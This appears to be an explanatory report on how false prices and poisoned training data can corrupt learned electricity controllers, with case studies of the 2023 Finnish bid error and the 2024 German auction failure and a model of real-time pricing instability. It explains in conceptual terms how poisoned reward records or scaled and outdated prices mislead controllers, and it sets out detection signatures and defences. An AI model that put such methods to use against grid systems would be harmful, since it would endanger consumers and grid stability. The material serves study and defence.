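# Data poisoning and price-signal manipulation against learned controllers that respond to market prices

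## How controllers act on prices, and where their data can be corrupted

Price-responsive controllers are programs that decide when a device or plant uses, stores or sells electricity based on prices or price forecasts. A home battery that charges when power is cheap uses one, as do some car chargers, heat pumps and factories. Many follow fixed rules or solve an optimisation problem, while others learn from past data. A controller's price signal is the price, forecast price or payment offer it receives. Demand response means shifting or cutting electricity use in response to prices or payments. An aggregator is a company that pools many customers' flexible demand and sells it to a utility or market.

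A learned controller acts on its data, so a false price or a falsified training record can change how a working battery behaves. Research on the problem combines power-system security with adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn, and nearly all of its evidence comes from simulation. Exposure in homes is still modest. ACER's *European retail markets for electricity and gas* (2026), a monitoring report from the EU agency for energy regulators, puts the share of EU households on dynamic contracts, whose price follows the wholesale market, at 7%. But ACER estimates that a household could have saved 20% on average, around 120 euros, in 2025 by switching to one and moving its consumption to cheaper hours.

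### One price, from the auction to the battery

Electricity in Germany cost 994.19 euros per megawatt-hour at 16:45 on 3 December 2026. The day-ahead auction set that price. It takes place at noon and sets prices for the following day, as pv magazine's *European electricity spot market shifts to 15-minute trading blocks* (2025) explains. One algorithm clears the coupled European markets together, within the limits of the transmission lines between them. According to EPEX SPOT's *Successful Implementation of 15-Minute Market Time Unit (MTU) in SDAC* (2025), it has used 15-minute intervals since the delivery day of 1 October 2025, so a controller that used to receive 24 prices a day now receives 96. Some markets also have a real-time price, which is updated close to delivery and isn't known the day before.

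*Strompreise in der Dunkelflaute* (Jendrischik, 2026) shows how the December auction price reached households. On the supplier Octopus Energy's dynamic tariff, the same quarter-hour cost 1.35 euros per kilowatt-hour, of which 99 cents was the auction price and the rest was network charges, taxes and the supplier's own costs. At six in the morning, the tariff had been 44.78 cents.

A home battery on this tariff receives the whole day's prices the afternoon before. Its controller uses them, along with the battery's charge, the expected sunshine and the household's likely use, to choose the quarter-hours in which to buy. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (Ruddick, 2026), a Brussels doctoral thesis, shows that Belgian day-ahead prices in 2024 were typically lowest around 04:00 and 13:00 and highest around 08:00 and 19:00. But on 3 December the tariff barely dipped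 at midday, falling to about 89 cents for three quarter-hours. A controller that had learned only that midday prices are low would have filled the battery at twice the night price.

Factories planning their week and anyone trading at real-time prices need price forecasts because no auction result exists yet. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, built a typical forecaster, a neural network that takes in the previous day's prices and the forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, and returns all of the next day's prices at once. They trained it on German prices from 2023 and 2024. The demand, wind and solar forecasts often come from other learned models, and errors in them carry through to the price forecast.

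The controller then sends its command, and the battery charges. A smart meter records how much electricity the house drew in each quarter-hour, and the supplier multiplies those readings by the prices to calculate the bill. The readings also become training data for the next demand forecast or the next version of the controller. If thousands of controllers send the same command, they shift demand, which changes the next price.

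### Three places where learning can sit

The forecaster can be the only part of a controller that learns. In Kortmann and Cramer's simulations, a neural network predicts the prices and an ordinary optimiser works out the cheapest production schedule for them. If the forecast is wrong, the optimiser still solves its problem correctly, so an engineer who inspects the optimiser will find no fault.

The controller itself can also be learned. It then computes no explicit schedule and instead uses what it learned from experience to respond to each combination of readings. Ruddick's own method, TreeC, learns decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. Most other methods use neural networks, which people can't read in that way.

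The third place where data can be corrupted is on the seller's side, in a programme that learns what prices or payments to offer. *CityLearn* (2020), which introduced a simulator for learned demand response, mentions one such programme, a pricing agent built to move peak demand towards the hours of peak renewable generation. These programmes learn from how customers respond, so corrupted responses affect every household on the tariff, including those whose own equipment and data are sound. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews a case in which poisoning could make a learned price-setter lose money or raise peak demand.

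### Learning by reward

Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. At each step the controller receives an observation, a set of readings such as the price, the weather and the battery's charge. It then takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over thousands of steps it learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run in each situation. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

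Wang and Zhang (2017), in *Energy Storage Arbitrage in Real-Time Markets via Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early version that is simple enough to follow by hand. The observation has two parts, the current price and the energy in the battery. There are three actions: charge at full rate, hold, or discharge at full rate. The obvious reward is cash, negative when the battery buys and positive when it sells. In simulation on real New England prices that reward failed to produce a profit, because every purchase counted as a loss and the battery grew too cautious to buy. So Wang and Zhang scored each trade against a running average of past prices, p̄:

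- charging earns (p̄ − p) × energy bought
- discharging earns (p − p̄) × energy sold
- holding earns nothing

With an average of 100 euros and a price of 40, buying one megawatt-hour scores +60. The controller keeps a table Q with one entry for every situation s and action a, an estimate of the total reward that follows, and updates it after each step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

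The reward received is r, and s′ is the battery's next situation. α sets how fast new experience overwrites old, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The max term takes the best entry for the next situation, so a good or bad score spreads to the situations that lead up to it. On an 8-megawatt-hour battery, again in simulation, this policy earned $28,027, compared with $5,845 for a threshold rule.

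Neural networks have since replaced the table in much of this work, but controllers still learn from observations, actions and rewards. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), the controller for a home battery observes past readings and short-term predictions, then sets the charging or discharging current. It is rewarded for profit and penalized for commands the battery cannot safely carry out.

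### Four names for corrupted data

The price enters Wang and Zhang's scheme twice, as an input to the controller and as part of the score it learns from. Suppose the average price is 100 euros and the true price is 160. If a trained controller receives a false reading of 40, it will charge the battery, and the owner will pay 160. The controller will behave correctly again once the reading is corrected. Corrupting the inputs of an already trained system is called input manipulation, or an evasion attack. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) concerns attacks of this type on a learned battery controller.

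Suppose the controller is still learning. It receives the true price of 160, but a corrupted record scores the purchase as if the price had been 40. The purchase therefore scores +60 instead of the correct −60. One such record moves the table's entry for "charge at 160" only part of the way toward +60. After enough of them, the battery buys at high prices even when the price data is correct, and it continues to do so after the attacker has left. This is data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an attacker controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples.

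A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that stays hidden until a particular input pattern appears. Testing on clean data will not reveal it, because the pattern is absent. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the later inputs.

The power industry's oldest name for this kind of attack is false data injection, which means feeding false measurements or prices into a system, whether or not it learns. Reda, Anwar and Mahmood (2021), in *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid*, trace it to state estimation, the calculation by which a control centre infers the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements. In the standard check for bad data, the centre uses its estimate x̂ and a model of the grid H to compute what every meter should show, Hx̂. It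 subtracts this from the actual readings y and raises an alarm if the squared size of the difference, ‖y − Hx̂‖², exceeds a threshold. The check catches a meter that disagrees with its neighbours, but it misses false readings that agree with one another and with the grid model, because they keep the difference small.

Kortmann and Cramer note that authors often treat "adversarial attack" (the machine-learning term) and "false data injection" as the same thing, although the terms come from different fields. Agah and colleagues likewise found an overlap between false data injection and data poisoning. The terms differ in where the false data goes. A false price sent to a thermostat with a fixed rule is only false data injection. If a trained policy reads the price, it is also input manipulation, and if the system stores the price and later trains on it, it becomes data poisoning.

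| Where learning sits | Poisoned in training | Manipulated after training |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | False past prices, demand or weather teach it a wrong link between conditions and price | A false wind or demand forecast today gives a false price forecast for tomorrow |
| Controller | False prices or scores teach it to buy at the wrong times | A false price or charge reading leads to one wrong action after another |
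| Price-setting programme | False customer responses teach it the wrong prices or payments | False current demand makes it send out a wrong offer |

To use a backdoor, an attacker must corrupt the same input twice, first in the training data to plant the trigger and then during operation to activate it. Agah and colleagues found far less work on poisoning than on evasion in power grids, and attributed this to an assumption that training is secure. That assumption looks weak for a battery that retrains on its own meter readings and on whatever prices it has received.

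Errors can also enter through training data and live readings without an attacker. Ruddick ran a real-world experiment alongside his simulations, which few in this field do, and two of his controllers did worse on real hardware. TreeC did worse because its training data did not represent real conditions well enough. Model predictive control, which re-plans continually from forecasts and live readings, did worse because those readings were not reliable enough.

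### What attackers want, and what studies let them know

The most obvious motive is money. Reda and colleagues list wrong customer bills and manipulated market prices among the possible consequences of attacks on the grid's data, and someone could profit from either. An attacker may also simply want to raise another party's costs. Kortmann and Cramer simulate this case for factories and find that the damage depends on the direction of the errors as well as their size. A battery, for example, chooses when to charge and discharge by ranking the hours by price. Adding 50 euros to every hour's price leaves the ranking unchanged, but a much smaller error can swap a cheap hour with an expensive one. An alarm based only on how far a forecast has moved can therefore miss errors that do damage.

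A third aim is to disturb the grid itself. *False Data Injection Threats in Active Distribution Systems* (2021), a survey, describes simulations on a 69-node test network in which false prices caused larger swings in demand, and more voltage violations, than false consumption readings did. Even a 10% cut in the price enlarged the swings. When buildings use learned controllers, feedback can worsen the disturbance, because one building's wrong action changes the conditions the others respond to next. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) cites a simulation of a group of such buildings in which an attack raised ramping, a measure of how abruptly total demand changes, by 41.43%. Both results come from simulations, so they don't show how a real distribution grid with protective equipment would have fared.

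Every estimate of this kind depends on an assumption about what the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes three cases. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between and may, for example, know the model's design but not its parameters. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and justifies white-box studies as a test of the worst case. Kortmann and Cramer's study is white-box, which suits their question of how much a factory could lose but gives an operator little information about how likely the loss is. Their earlier work found significant losses even without explicit knowledge of the forecasting and scheduling models, so the white-box assumption is not a reason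 to dismiss the threat.

Defences depend on the same assumptions. Data sanitising means finding and removing suspect records before or during training. Adversarial training means training a system on deliberately disturbed inputs so that it withstands them, and Agah and colleagues write it as a contest:

min over θ of max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The inner step searches for the disturbance δ to the input x that maximises L, the error against the correct answer y. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to keep that error small under the disturbance. In two studies that Kortmann and Cramer cite, one on solar forecasts and one on wind forecasts, adversarial training made the forecasters more robust but less accurate. NIST warns that researchers have repeatedly published defences tested against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks have then broken them.

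### Five places to look for a signature

A signature is an observable trace of an attack. An operator can look for signatures in prices, readings, learned parameters, actions and costs, but events unrelated to an attack leave similar traces in all five.

Genuine prices are now so extreme that manipulated ones are hard to spot. Enkhardt (2026), in *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen*, reported that the average for 3 December 2026 was 558.05 euros per megawatt-hour, the highest since autumn 2022, and that the average over the peak-load hours was the highest ever for the German-Luxembourg market zone. The previous daily high of the year had been about 351 euros. An alarm set on the year's earlier prices would have gone off all day, although the causes were only still air, cloud and expensive gas. Less than a month before, Brendel and Wertz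 (2026), in *Europe Power Prices Shoot Above €600 as Wind Collapses*, had reported a similar but smaller jump. *France hits record 800 hours of negative, zero electricity prices* (2026) shows how common prices at or below zero have become. Fixed limits do not help much either: the 2026 home-battery study lists a price range of −1 to 20 euros per kilowatt-hour, and the top of that range is nearly fifteen times the December peak.

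Checking a price against a reference works better than setting limits on it. The day-ahead price is public, so an operator can compare the price a device received with the auction result, and any mismatch needs explaining. Comparing prices between neighbouring countries is a weaker test because real prices can differ widely. In the quarter-hour when Germany paid 994 euros, Poland paid 946 and France 418, because the lines between price zones were too small to even out the difference. A forecast price can't be checked against an official one until the auction has cleared.

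Some false readings are physically impossible, such as solar output at night, and a simple rule removes them. Plausible ones are harder to detect. Agah and colleagues describe a study in which false temperatures that were off by only a degree caused large errors in a demand forecast, and a weather service can be off by that much on any day. A sudden change is not suspicious in itself either. Jendrischik reports that German onshore wind power started 2 December at around 22 gigawatts and was forecast to fall below 12 by late evening.

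Poisoning alters the learned parameters, the numbers inside the model, so these would be the natural place to look for it. In Wang and Zhang's table, an engineer could look up the entry for charging at a high price and see that it was too favourable. Kortmann and Cramer's forecaster has 374,000 parameters, none of which can be interpreted alone. An engineer can only track how much they change from one training to the next, and they also change for legitimate reasons, such as rising fuel prices, the seasons, and the market's switch from 24 prices a day to 96 in October 2025.

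Odd actions are the most visible trace of corrupted data, and perhaps the easiest to misread. A learning controller tries random actions on purpose to find out what they bring, so a battery that buys at the evening peak has not necessarily been hacked. Wang and Zhang's battery made no profit in its first 300 simulated hours for this reason. With the cruder of their two rewards, it also traded while prices were flat, which was a design fault. The right behaviour also changes with the market, so a controller that suddenly reverses its habits may be responding correctly to new prices. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) scaled all buying and selling prices by factors from 0.1 to 2 in its simulations. The most profitable strategy was to rely on the grid when prices were low, and to use the battery and accept the wear when they were high.

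Costs matter most to the owner, but the data on them arrive last and are noisy. The December price jump, which involved no tampering, affected households on dynamic tariffs at once (Abendzeitung, *Dunkelflaute und teures Gas treiben Strompreise in die Höhe*, 2026). ACER's average saving of 120 euros a year is 10 euros a month, and buying ten kilowatt-hours at that day's peak instead of at six in the morning would have cost 9 euros more. An attack that wiped out the whole benefit of a smart battery could therefore go unnoticed in one cold week's bill. A more useful measure is the difference between what the household paid and what it would have paid had the same controller read the true prices. This difference exposes a manipulated input but misses poisoning, because a poisoned controller makes bad choices on true prices too. To detect poisoning, the operator needs to compare the controller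 with a second one trained on records known to be clean. An aggregator with thousands of batteries is better placed than a household to make either comparison, provided it has kept both the prices each device received and the prices the market published.

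## Market errors that sent wrong prices to real consumers

Checking received prices against published ones does not catch errors in the published prices themselves. A trading company's mistaken bid distorted Finland's auction prices for 24 November 2023, and a software fault at an exchange distorted Germany's for 26 June 2024. In both cases, the distorted prices reached households and factories as official prices. Neither event was an attack, and people, timers and other fixed rules, rather than learned controllers, almost certainly controlled most of the demand that responded. But both events involved real consumers and real grids, unlike nearly all the other evidence on false prices.

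### A wind farm multiplied by a thousand

Kinect Energy, a power trading company, had planned to buy electricity in Finland for Friday 24 November. The company told the Finnish energy regulator that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's output forecast by a thousand, MTV Uutiset reported. A stand-in trader who did not know this then offered to sell an average of 5,787 megawatt-hours for each hour of the day. Finland was consuming about 11,000 megawatts at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023), so the company had sold electricity it did not have, equal to about half the country's consumption.

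The bid displaced real power stations from the auction, and the price fell to −500 euros per megawatt-hour, the lowest the auction allows. At a negative price, the seller pays the buyer. The price stayed there for ten hours from 3pm Finnish time. Argus' *Finland probes investigation into bidding error* (2023) reported that the day's average was −203.40 euros, while the average for the Nordic region was 35.28.

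The exchange, Nord Pool, had a chance to stop the bid. Its software flagged the bid as an outlier with a red alarm, according to the journalist Gert Ove Mollestad in *Finland's Black Friday*, a podcast by the energy news service Montel. Staff normally check such bids with the customer, but this time nobody did before the auction ran.

After the prices were published, the grid operator Fingrid asked the exchanges to rerun the auction, but they refused. Maarit Uusitalo, a manager at Fingrid, told Montel that the Nordic countries had no second auction and that the European process had no step for removing a wrong bid. Nord Pool (2023) encouraged its members to trade in the later markets, which run up to and during delivery. The false price therefore stood from Thursday afternoon until the last hour of delivery on Friday night.

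### A thousand megawatts of extra demand

That Thursday evening, the grid operator Fingrid explained in *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices and no price steer* (2023) that the price did not reflect the state of the system, and asked consumers to behave as they would on a normal Friday. The retailer Vaasan Sähkö passed the request on to its customers in *Electricity market* (2023) and confirmed that the price would not change.

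Many customers could earn money by ignoring the request. Haakana, Haapaniemi and colleagues (2024) calculated the possible earnings of a household on a market-price contract in *Sähkömarkkinan hintavolatiliteetin vaikutukset sähkön kulutusjoustoon ja sähkönjakelujärjestelmään*, a study from LUT University in Finland. The market paid 50 cents for each kilowatt-hour used, and taxes and network charges came to about 8 cents. A household that drew 10 kilowatts for all ten hours would have earned more than 40 euros.

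Finland's consumption rose about 1,000 megawatts above that of a normal Friday, and Haakana and colleagues attribute practically all of the increase to small customers. In their metered sample of 1,493 customers on market-price contracts, use climbed when the price reached −500 euros and returned to normal when the price did. Uusitalo described a jump of about 1,000 megawatts at the start of the first hour at the floor price. Such a jump is dangerous for local networks because engineers design them on the assumption that households don't all switch on at once. A second paper by the LUT group, *Effects of negative spot market prices on electricity distribution network loading* (2024), reports that fuses melted at many customers' connections, as did some of the network's own fuses.

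The national grid faced a possible shortage, because producers whose power stations had lost out in the auction might shut them down and Kinect might abandon its obligation to deliver. The Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023), a note from the Finnish government to EU ministers, describes how close Finland came to a huge electricity deficit lasting half a day. Fingrid persuaded the producers to stay ready, and Kinect bought back the missing electricity in the intraday market, which opens after the auction. Producers offered it at 70 to 80 euros per megawatt-hour, although that market's price limit was near 10,000. Fingrid's *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023) reported that by Friday afternoon the control room was working almost as on any weekday.

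Households on market-price contracts gained from the error at the expense of companies. World Kinect (2024), the trader's parent company, reported a quarterly gross profit of $232.4 million, which would have been $280.4 million without the error. Within days of the event, Riku Merikoski, an analyst at the energy company Axpo, told Montel that the total cost was probably well above 100 million euros. His estimate included losses by Finnish and Swedish producers, and by retailers whose demand forecasts had failed because nobody had expected customers to use so much electricity.

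### Two German prices for the same day

The German case began at 10:08 on 25 June 2024, when a feature upgrade made the trading system of the exchange EPEX SPOT unavailable to customers. SDAC (2024), the official incident report by the operators of the coupled European auction, gives a detailed timeline. EPEX SPOT deactivated the upgrade, but customers still could not connect properly. The exchanges extended the bidding deadline from 12:00 to 12:20, but this was not enough. The final deadline passed at 13:05, and the European auction went ahead without EPEX SPOT's bids from Germany and its neighbours. This was the sixth partial failure of the coupling in more than 3,700 auctions since 2014.

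EPEX SPOT then ran a separate auction for each country and published the results at 15:06. The German auction could not use cross-border lines, although Germany had recently been covering part of its night-time demand with cheap imports. The price for the hour from six to seven the next morning was 2,325.83 euros per megawatt-hour, according to a paper from the Berlin state parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. Germany had two official day-ahead prices for the same hours. Ostrom's *Technical Error at the EPEX* (2024), a notice from a supplier of dynamic tariffs, put the day's German average at 492.04 euros on EPEX SPOT and about 103 on the two other exchanges.

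The failure distorted both prices, so the lower one can't be treated as the true price. In its *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024* (2024), EPEX SPOT pointed out that its competitors' auction had received all of the cross-border capacity that day, including what EPEX SPOT's bidders would normally have used. EPEX SPOT (2024) also insisted that it had calculated its own prices correctly from the bids it received. The Finnish price was also calculated correctly, from a set of bids that included an absurd one.

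Customers had only the afternoon and evening to react before the expensive day began. heise online's *Technical error on the electricity exchange* noted that suppliers such as Tibber and Awattar pass EPEX SPOT's prices directly to households, so anyone who charged a car without checking the price faced a much higher bill. An 11-kilowatt home charger running from six to seven would have used almost 26 euros' worth of electricity before taxes and network charges, compared with about one euro at the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that heise online considered realistic. Awattar warned its customers by email. SteelOrbis' *Germany's Feralpi Stahl resumes production after electricity price crisis* (2024) reported that the steelmaker stopped production for 24 hours to avoid the prices. These individual reactions don't provide a figure for Germany comparable to the thousand megawatts in Finland.

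SDAC found no threat to grid security anywhere in Europe. Buyers on EPEX SPOT, including households on dynamic tariffs, bore most of the visible cost, while anyone with a large battery or spare wind or hydropower to sell profited. Grid operators also paid about 990,000 euros in compensation to traders with long-term rights to use the lines between Denmark and its neighbours.

### Price limits and repeat auctions

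A price limit caps the damage from a bad bid but does not prevent it. In Finland, the minimum price capped what a household could earn by wasting electricity. Merikoski called it pure luck that the error was on the selling side, because a false purchase would have pushed prices towards the maximum of 4,000 euros. Finland asked the EU to consider reducing that maximum to between 1,000 and 2,000 euros, which would have cut off the German peak six months later. But Finland conceded in its note to the Council of the European Union that a lower maximum would exclude the most expensive power stations and the customers who would cut their demand only for a very high payment, whose offers a grid needs most in a real shortage.

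The limits can also change in response to prices. A price below −350 euros, which is 70% of the lower limit, triggers a review procedure, and SEMOpx's *Harmonized Minimum and Maximum Clearing Price* (2023) shows that the Finnish price triggered one. The operators began a month-long observation period on 24 November, as they would have after a genuine price.

A repeat auction would have dealt more directly with the Finnish error, which was a single wrong bid. The usual objection is that power stations need their schedules for the next day, but Merikoski thought even a five-hour delay would have been minor by comparison. The German incident supports him to some extent. EPEX SPOT's failure also cut the Nordic countries off from the rest of Europe, yet they published their joint prices at 17:40 that day, and their rules allowed a postponement until 20:00. Finland had no rule permitting a rerun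 after publication. In Germany, the extreme price came out of the fallback auction itself, and a rerun doesn't help when a market has lost its connections to its neighbours.

Documented rule changes were modest by late 2024. Finland had asked for exchanges to have the power and the duty to correct obvious errors. In *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024), the Norwegian regulator RME found that Nord Pool had not breached its obligations under the existing rules, and referred the lessons to a revision of EU law that was still under discussion. Kinect added checks on its bids. After the German incident, the operators improved some procedures for announcing fallback auctions, and EPEX SPOT's council of members considered proposals to keep markets coupled for as long as possible, according to MNI.

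### What a learned controller would have done

Any battery controller that followed the official price on these two days, learned or not, benefited its owner. In Finland it would have earned money by charging in the afternoon, and in Germany it would have saved money by waiting. The prices didn't reflect supply and demand, but customers were still billed at those prices. Under input manipulation, the controller reads a different price from the one the owner pays, so these accidents don't indicate how much an owner would lose to an attack.

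The same link limits what price checks can achieve. On both days, a device's price would have matched the published one exactly. Comparing the price with a forecast would have raised an alarm in Finland, where Montel's host put the expected price at 60 euros, and comparing prices between exchanges would have raised one in Germany. But a controller that used the plausible price instead of the suspicious one would have cost its owner money. Such an alarm is useful to a grid operator or an aggregator, who can investigate, but it's a poor reason for a home battery to override its tariff.

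The Finnish data show that a false price can move as much demand as a genuine one. On 5 January 2024, during a cold spell, real scarcity pushed Finnish prices close to 2,000 euros, and peak demand was almost 1,000 megawatts lower than on the previous two days. News coverage and a warning of possible shortages contributed to that drop. When the false price appeared the previous November, public messages urged people not to respond, but demand still rose by about as much. A controller that reads only prices and its own sensors would not have received Fingrid's request.

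It is harder to establish how much of this demand was automated. In the January week, about a third of the market-price customers studied by Haakana and colleagues used less electricity when prices were higher. Their use often peaked after ten at night or just after midnight, so the researchers inferred that it was probably partly automated. But old timer switches that heat houses at night produce the same pattern, and 12% of the fixed-price customers also showed it, though they had no reason to follow the market. The meter data do not identify any learned controllers, and the response of people and timers does not show how a learned controller would behave.

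Both days also left records that learned systems may train on. The training period of Kortmann and Cramer's price forecaster, for example, includes the June incident. Such a record amounts to accidental poisoning, and a filter based on price size would handle it badly. The distorted German average of 492 euros was only the highest since 1 September 2022, as Ostrom noted, so genuine prices had been that high during the energy crisis. A list of known faulty days would be safer than a threshold. Experiments would have to test whether one such day noticeably changes a trained model. The accidents also can't show how demand and price might drive each other into instability, because a day-ahead price is already fixed when consumers respond to it.

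### The record of deliberate attacks

A search of public sources up to December 2026 found no documented deliberate attack on a learned price-responsive controller. In Finland, the media initially asked whether someone had meant to harm the system. The government warned in a note that someone with bad intentions could exploit the same weakness anywhere in Europe, but this warning concerned auctions and is not evidence of an attack on a controller.

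The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence of safety, since an attack on a home battery could go unnoticed in the bill. Even conspicuous failures can be hard to trace from outside. The public version of Kinect's account omits exactly how the error arose, as a trade secret. After the German incident, several media outlets blamed a power outage, a story that EPEX SPOT traced to a 2011 message in its own archive (*Rectification following false news reports*, 2024). Legal records are no clearer. Nord Pool reminds its members that a mistaken order can count as market manipulation even without intent, so a finding of manipulation would not prove that there had been an attacker.

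## False prices in a model of the real-time pricing loop

Real-time prices, unlike the day-ahead prices in the Finnish and German incidents, form a loop with demand. The operator announces a price, consumers adjust their demand, and the operator uses that demand to calculate the next price. A false price can therefore harm customers who never received it, because it distorts the demand used to set everyone's next price.

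*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) found that passing wholesale prices straight to consumers could make this loop more volatile and less able to absorb unexpected changes. *Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids* (Tan, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues, 2013) examined how false prices would affect the loop, and the same group extended the analysis in *Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Electric Power Grids* (2015).

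In their model, one operator announces one price to everybody at regular intervals. Suppliers produce more when the price is higher, and consumers use less. The operator doesn't know how individual households respond and sees only past totals. Real programmes came close to this. In Illinois, the utility ComEd already charged some households the hourly wholesale price, and one of its services used that price to control their air conditioners automatically.

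### When a price error dies out

Price elasticity is the percentage by which demand changes when the price changes by 1%. Tan and colleagues used an elasticity of −0.8 in their examples, so a 1% price rise cuts price-responsive demand by 0.8%. The rest of demand, such as cooking and basic lighting, does not respond to the price. For supply, they fitted a straight line to half-hourly data from New South Wales. On that line, supply rises by 152 megawatts for each extra dollar per megawatt-hour.

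The marginal demand-supply ratio, h, compares the two responses:

h = megawatts of demand lost per extra dollar ÷ megawatts of supply gained per extra dollar

Demand on a curve like the one in their example is most sensitive to price when electricity is cheap. At a price of 20 dollars, demand in the example falls by about 222 megawatts for each extra dollar, so h is 222 ÷ 152, or about 1.46. At 40 dollars, it falls by only about 64 megawatts per dollar, and h is 0.42.

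Under the simplest pricing rule, the operator assumes that demand will stay as it was in the last period and picks the price at which suppliers produce that amount. The ratio h then determines whether a price error shrinks or grows. Suppose the price is 10 dollars too high. Consumers use less, the operator sees low demand, and the next price is too low by h times 10 dollars. If h is 0.8, the error goes from 10 to −8 to 6.4 and eventually dies out. If h is 1.2, the error goes from 10 to −12 to 14.4 and keeps growing until the price hits the market's limits. Economists know this pattern from the textbook cobweb model. A loop is stable if a limited disturbance causes only limited swings, and in this simple linear case it is stable when h is below 1.

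The simple rule can fail without an attacker. In a simulation by Tan and colleagues, the price bounced between its limits of 1 and 200 dollars, and the surges in demand overloaded four power lines. They proved in their *Supplementary File* that the rule can't be stable from every starting price when the demand curve has constant elasticity. It failed most easily when the price was low and demand was elastic.

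Automation tends to raise the ratio. Roozbehani and colleagues used a related ratio, the elasticity of consumers relative to that of producers, and showed that the market becomes more volatile and eventually unstable as that ratio rises. In 2011 they warned that demand response and storage were likely to increase volatility, but the published version of their paper says only that this could happen.

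### Correcting the last error

Tan and colleagues needed a loop that was stable before anyone tampered with it, so they gave the operator a better rule:

next price = last price − [2η ÷ (s′ + |w′|)] × (supply − demand)

Here s′ and |w′| are the responses of supply and demand to price, in megawatts per dollar. The price falls if supply exceeded demand in the last period and rises if demand exceeded supply. The gain η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the operator reacts.

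In the linear model, each update multiplies the price error by 1 − 2η. A gain of 0.5 removes the error in one step. A gain of 0.2 leaves 60% of it, so an error of 10 dollars becomes 6 and then 3.6. A gain of 0.8 also leaves 60% but reverses the sign, so the price overshoots in alternating directions, as in the cobweb. Raising the gain above 0.5 therefore makes the price oscillate without correcting the error any faster.

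The operator must estimate the demand response from past prices and consumption. According to the supplement, the loop stays stable as long as the operator underestimates that response by less than a fraction 1 − η, which is half at a gain of 0.5. Overestimating it only makes the corrections smaller.

### Prices scaled down and prices out of date

False prices in the study are either scaled, meaning the true price multiplied by a fixed factor, or outdated, meaning the true price from an earlier period. In the linear model, the loop is at risk only if consumers receive scaled-down prices or if more than half of them receive outdated ones.

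Falsely low prices can destabilize the loop because they move consumers to a part of the demand curve where demand changes more per dollar. At an elasticity of −0.8, when the true price changes by a dollar, a household that receives half the true price changes its demand by 1.74 times as many kilowatts as one that receives the full price. The operator's rule is still tuned to the old response, so it overcorrects. A gain below about 0.57 would keep the linear loop stable even if every consumer received half the true price. Inflated prices make consumers less responsive and stabilize the loop, but the affected households go without electricity they would have bought at the true price.

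A household that receives an old price cuts its demand in response to a shortage that may already have passed. Consumers with the current price pull demand the other way, and as long as they account for at least half of the price-responsive demand, the linear loop is stable at any gain between 0 and 1, however old the other consumers' prices are. When more than half of that demand responds to old prices, the range of stable gains shrinks as that share grows and as the prices get older. If every consumer's price is one period old, the gain has to be below 0.5 for the loop to be stable.

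These conditions concern instability, but a stable loop can still do harm. Tan and colleagues noted that isolated jumps, random errors and temporary drifts in the price would not destabilise the linear loop but would widen the gap between supply and demand and raise costs. Giraldo, Cárdenas and Quijano (2014) argued in *Attenuating the Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids* that someone who can alter a price has no reason to only scale or delay it. In their simulations, other small, repeated changes caused a larger mismatch. The one-half threshold is best read as a result about outdated prices rather than a general safety margin for operators.

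### A simulated district of 1,405 houses

Tan and colleagues tested their results in GridLAB-D, a program that simulates local power networks and records overloads. The district had 1,405 houses and 1,944 transformers. Each house's demand had a fixed part, scaled from real demand in New South Wales in March 2013, and a price-responsive part, whose elasticity varied around −0.8 from house to house. The price changed every half-hour, the gain was 0.5, and the data covered 22 days. Without false prices, the loop settled within hours and then followed the daily rise and fall of demand.

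When most houses received heavily reduced prices, price and demand swung severely and lines repeatedly exceeded their limits. When all houses received outdated prices, the worst overload reached 350% of the equipment's rating, at which point real circuit breakers would have opened and blacked out the area. When about two-thirds of the houses received outdated prices, the loop began to swing and then settled without any emergency, and an operator could have mistaken the calm days that followed for a recovery. The loop diverged again from the twelfth day, after ordinary demand had changed.

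The simulated loop remained stable when fewer than half the houses received old prices, even when houses added random consumption or postponed part of their use by up to a day. When more than half received old prices, postponed consumption made the swings worse.

The most useful sign of a problem in these runs is the mismatch between scheduled generation and actual demand. It stays close to zero when the loop is stable, but changes sign and grows when the loop is unstable. An excessively high gain or a poor estimate of how consumers respond produces the same pattern, so the mismatch alone can't establish that someone has attacked the loop.

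Feedback also protects the grid against some false prices. In a small simulated transmission system, Tan and colleagues compared their feedback rule with one that calculated prices from a complete model of consumer demand, without feedback. When prices were scaled down, up to 40% of the electricity was lost in the lines with the calculated prices, compared with 14.1% with the feedback rule, which reacted to the extra demand. When prices were outdated, however, losses were 15.7% with feedback and stayed at the normal level of 3.45% without it. The comparison is of limited practical use because no operator has a complete model of its customers' demand.

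### Testing the straight-line assumption

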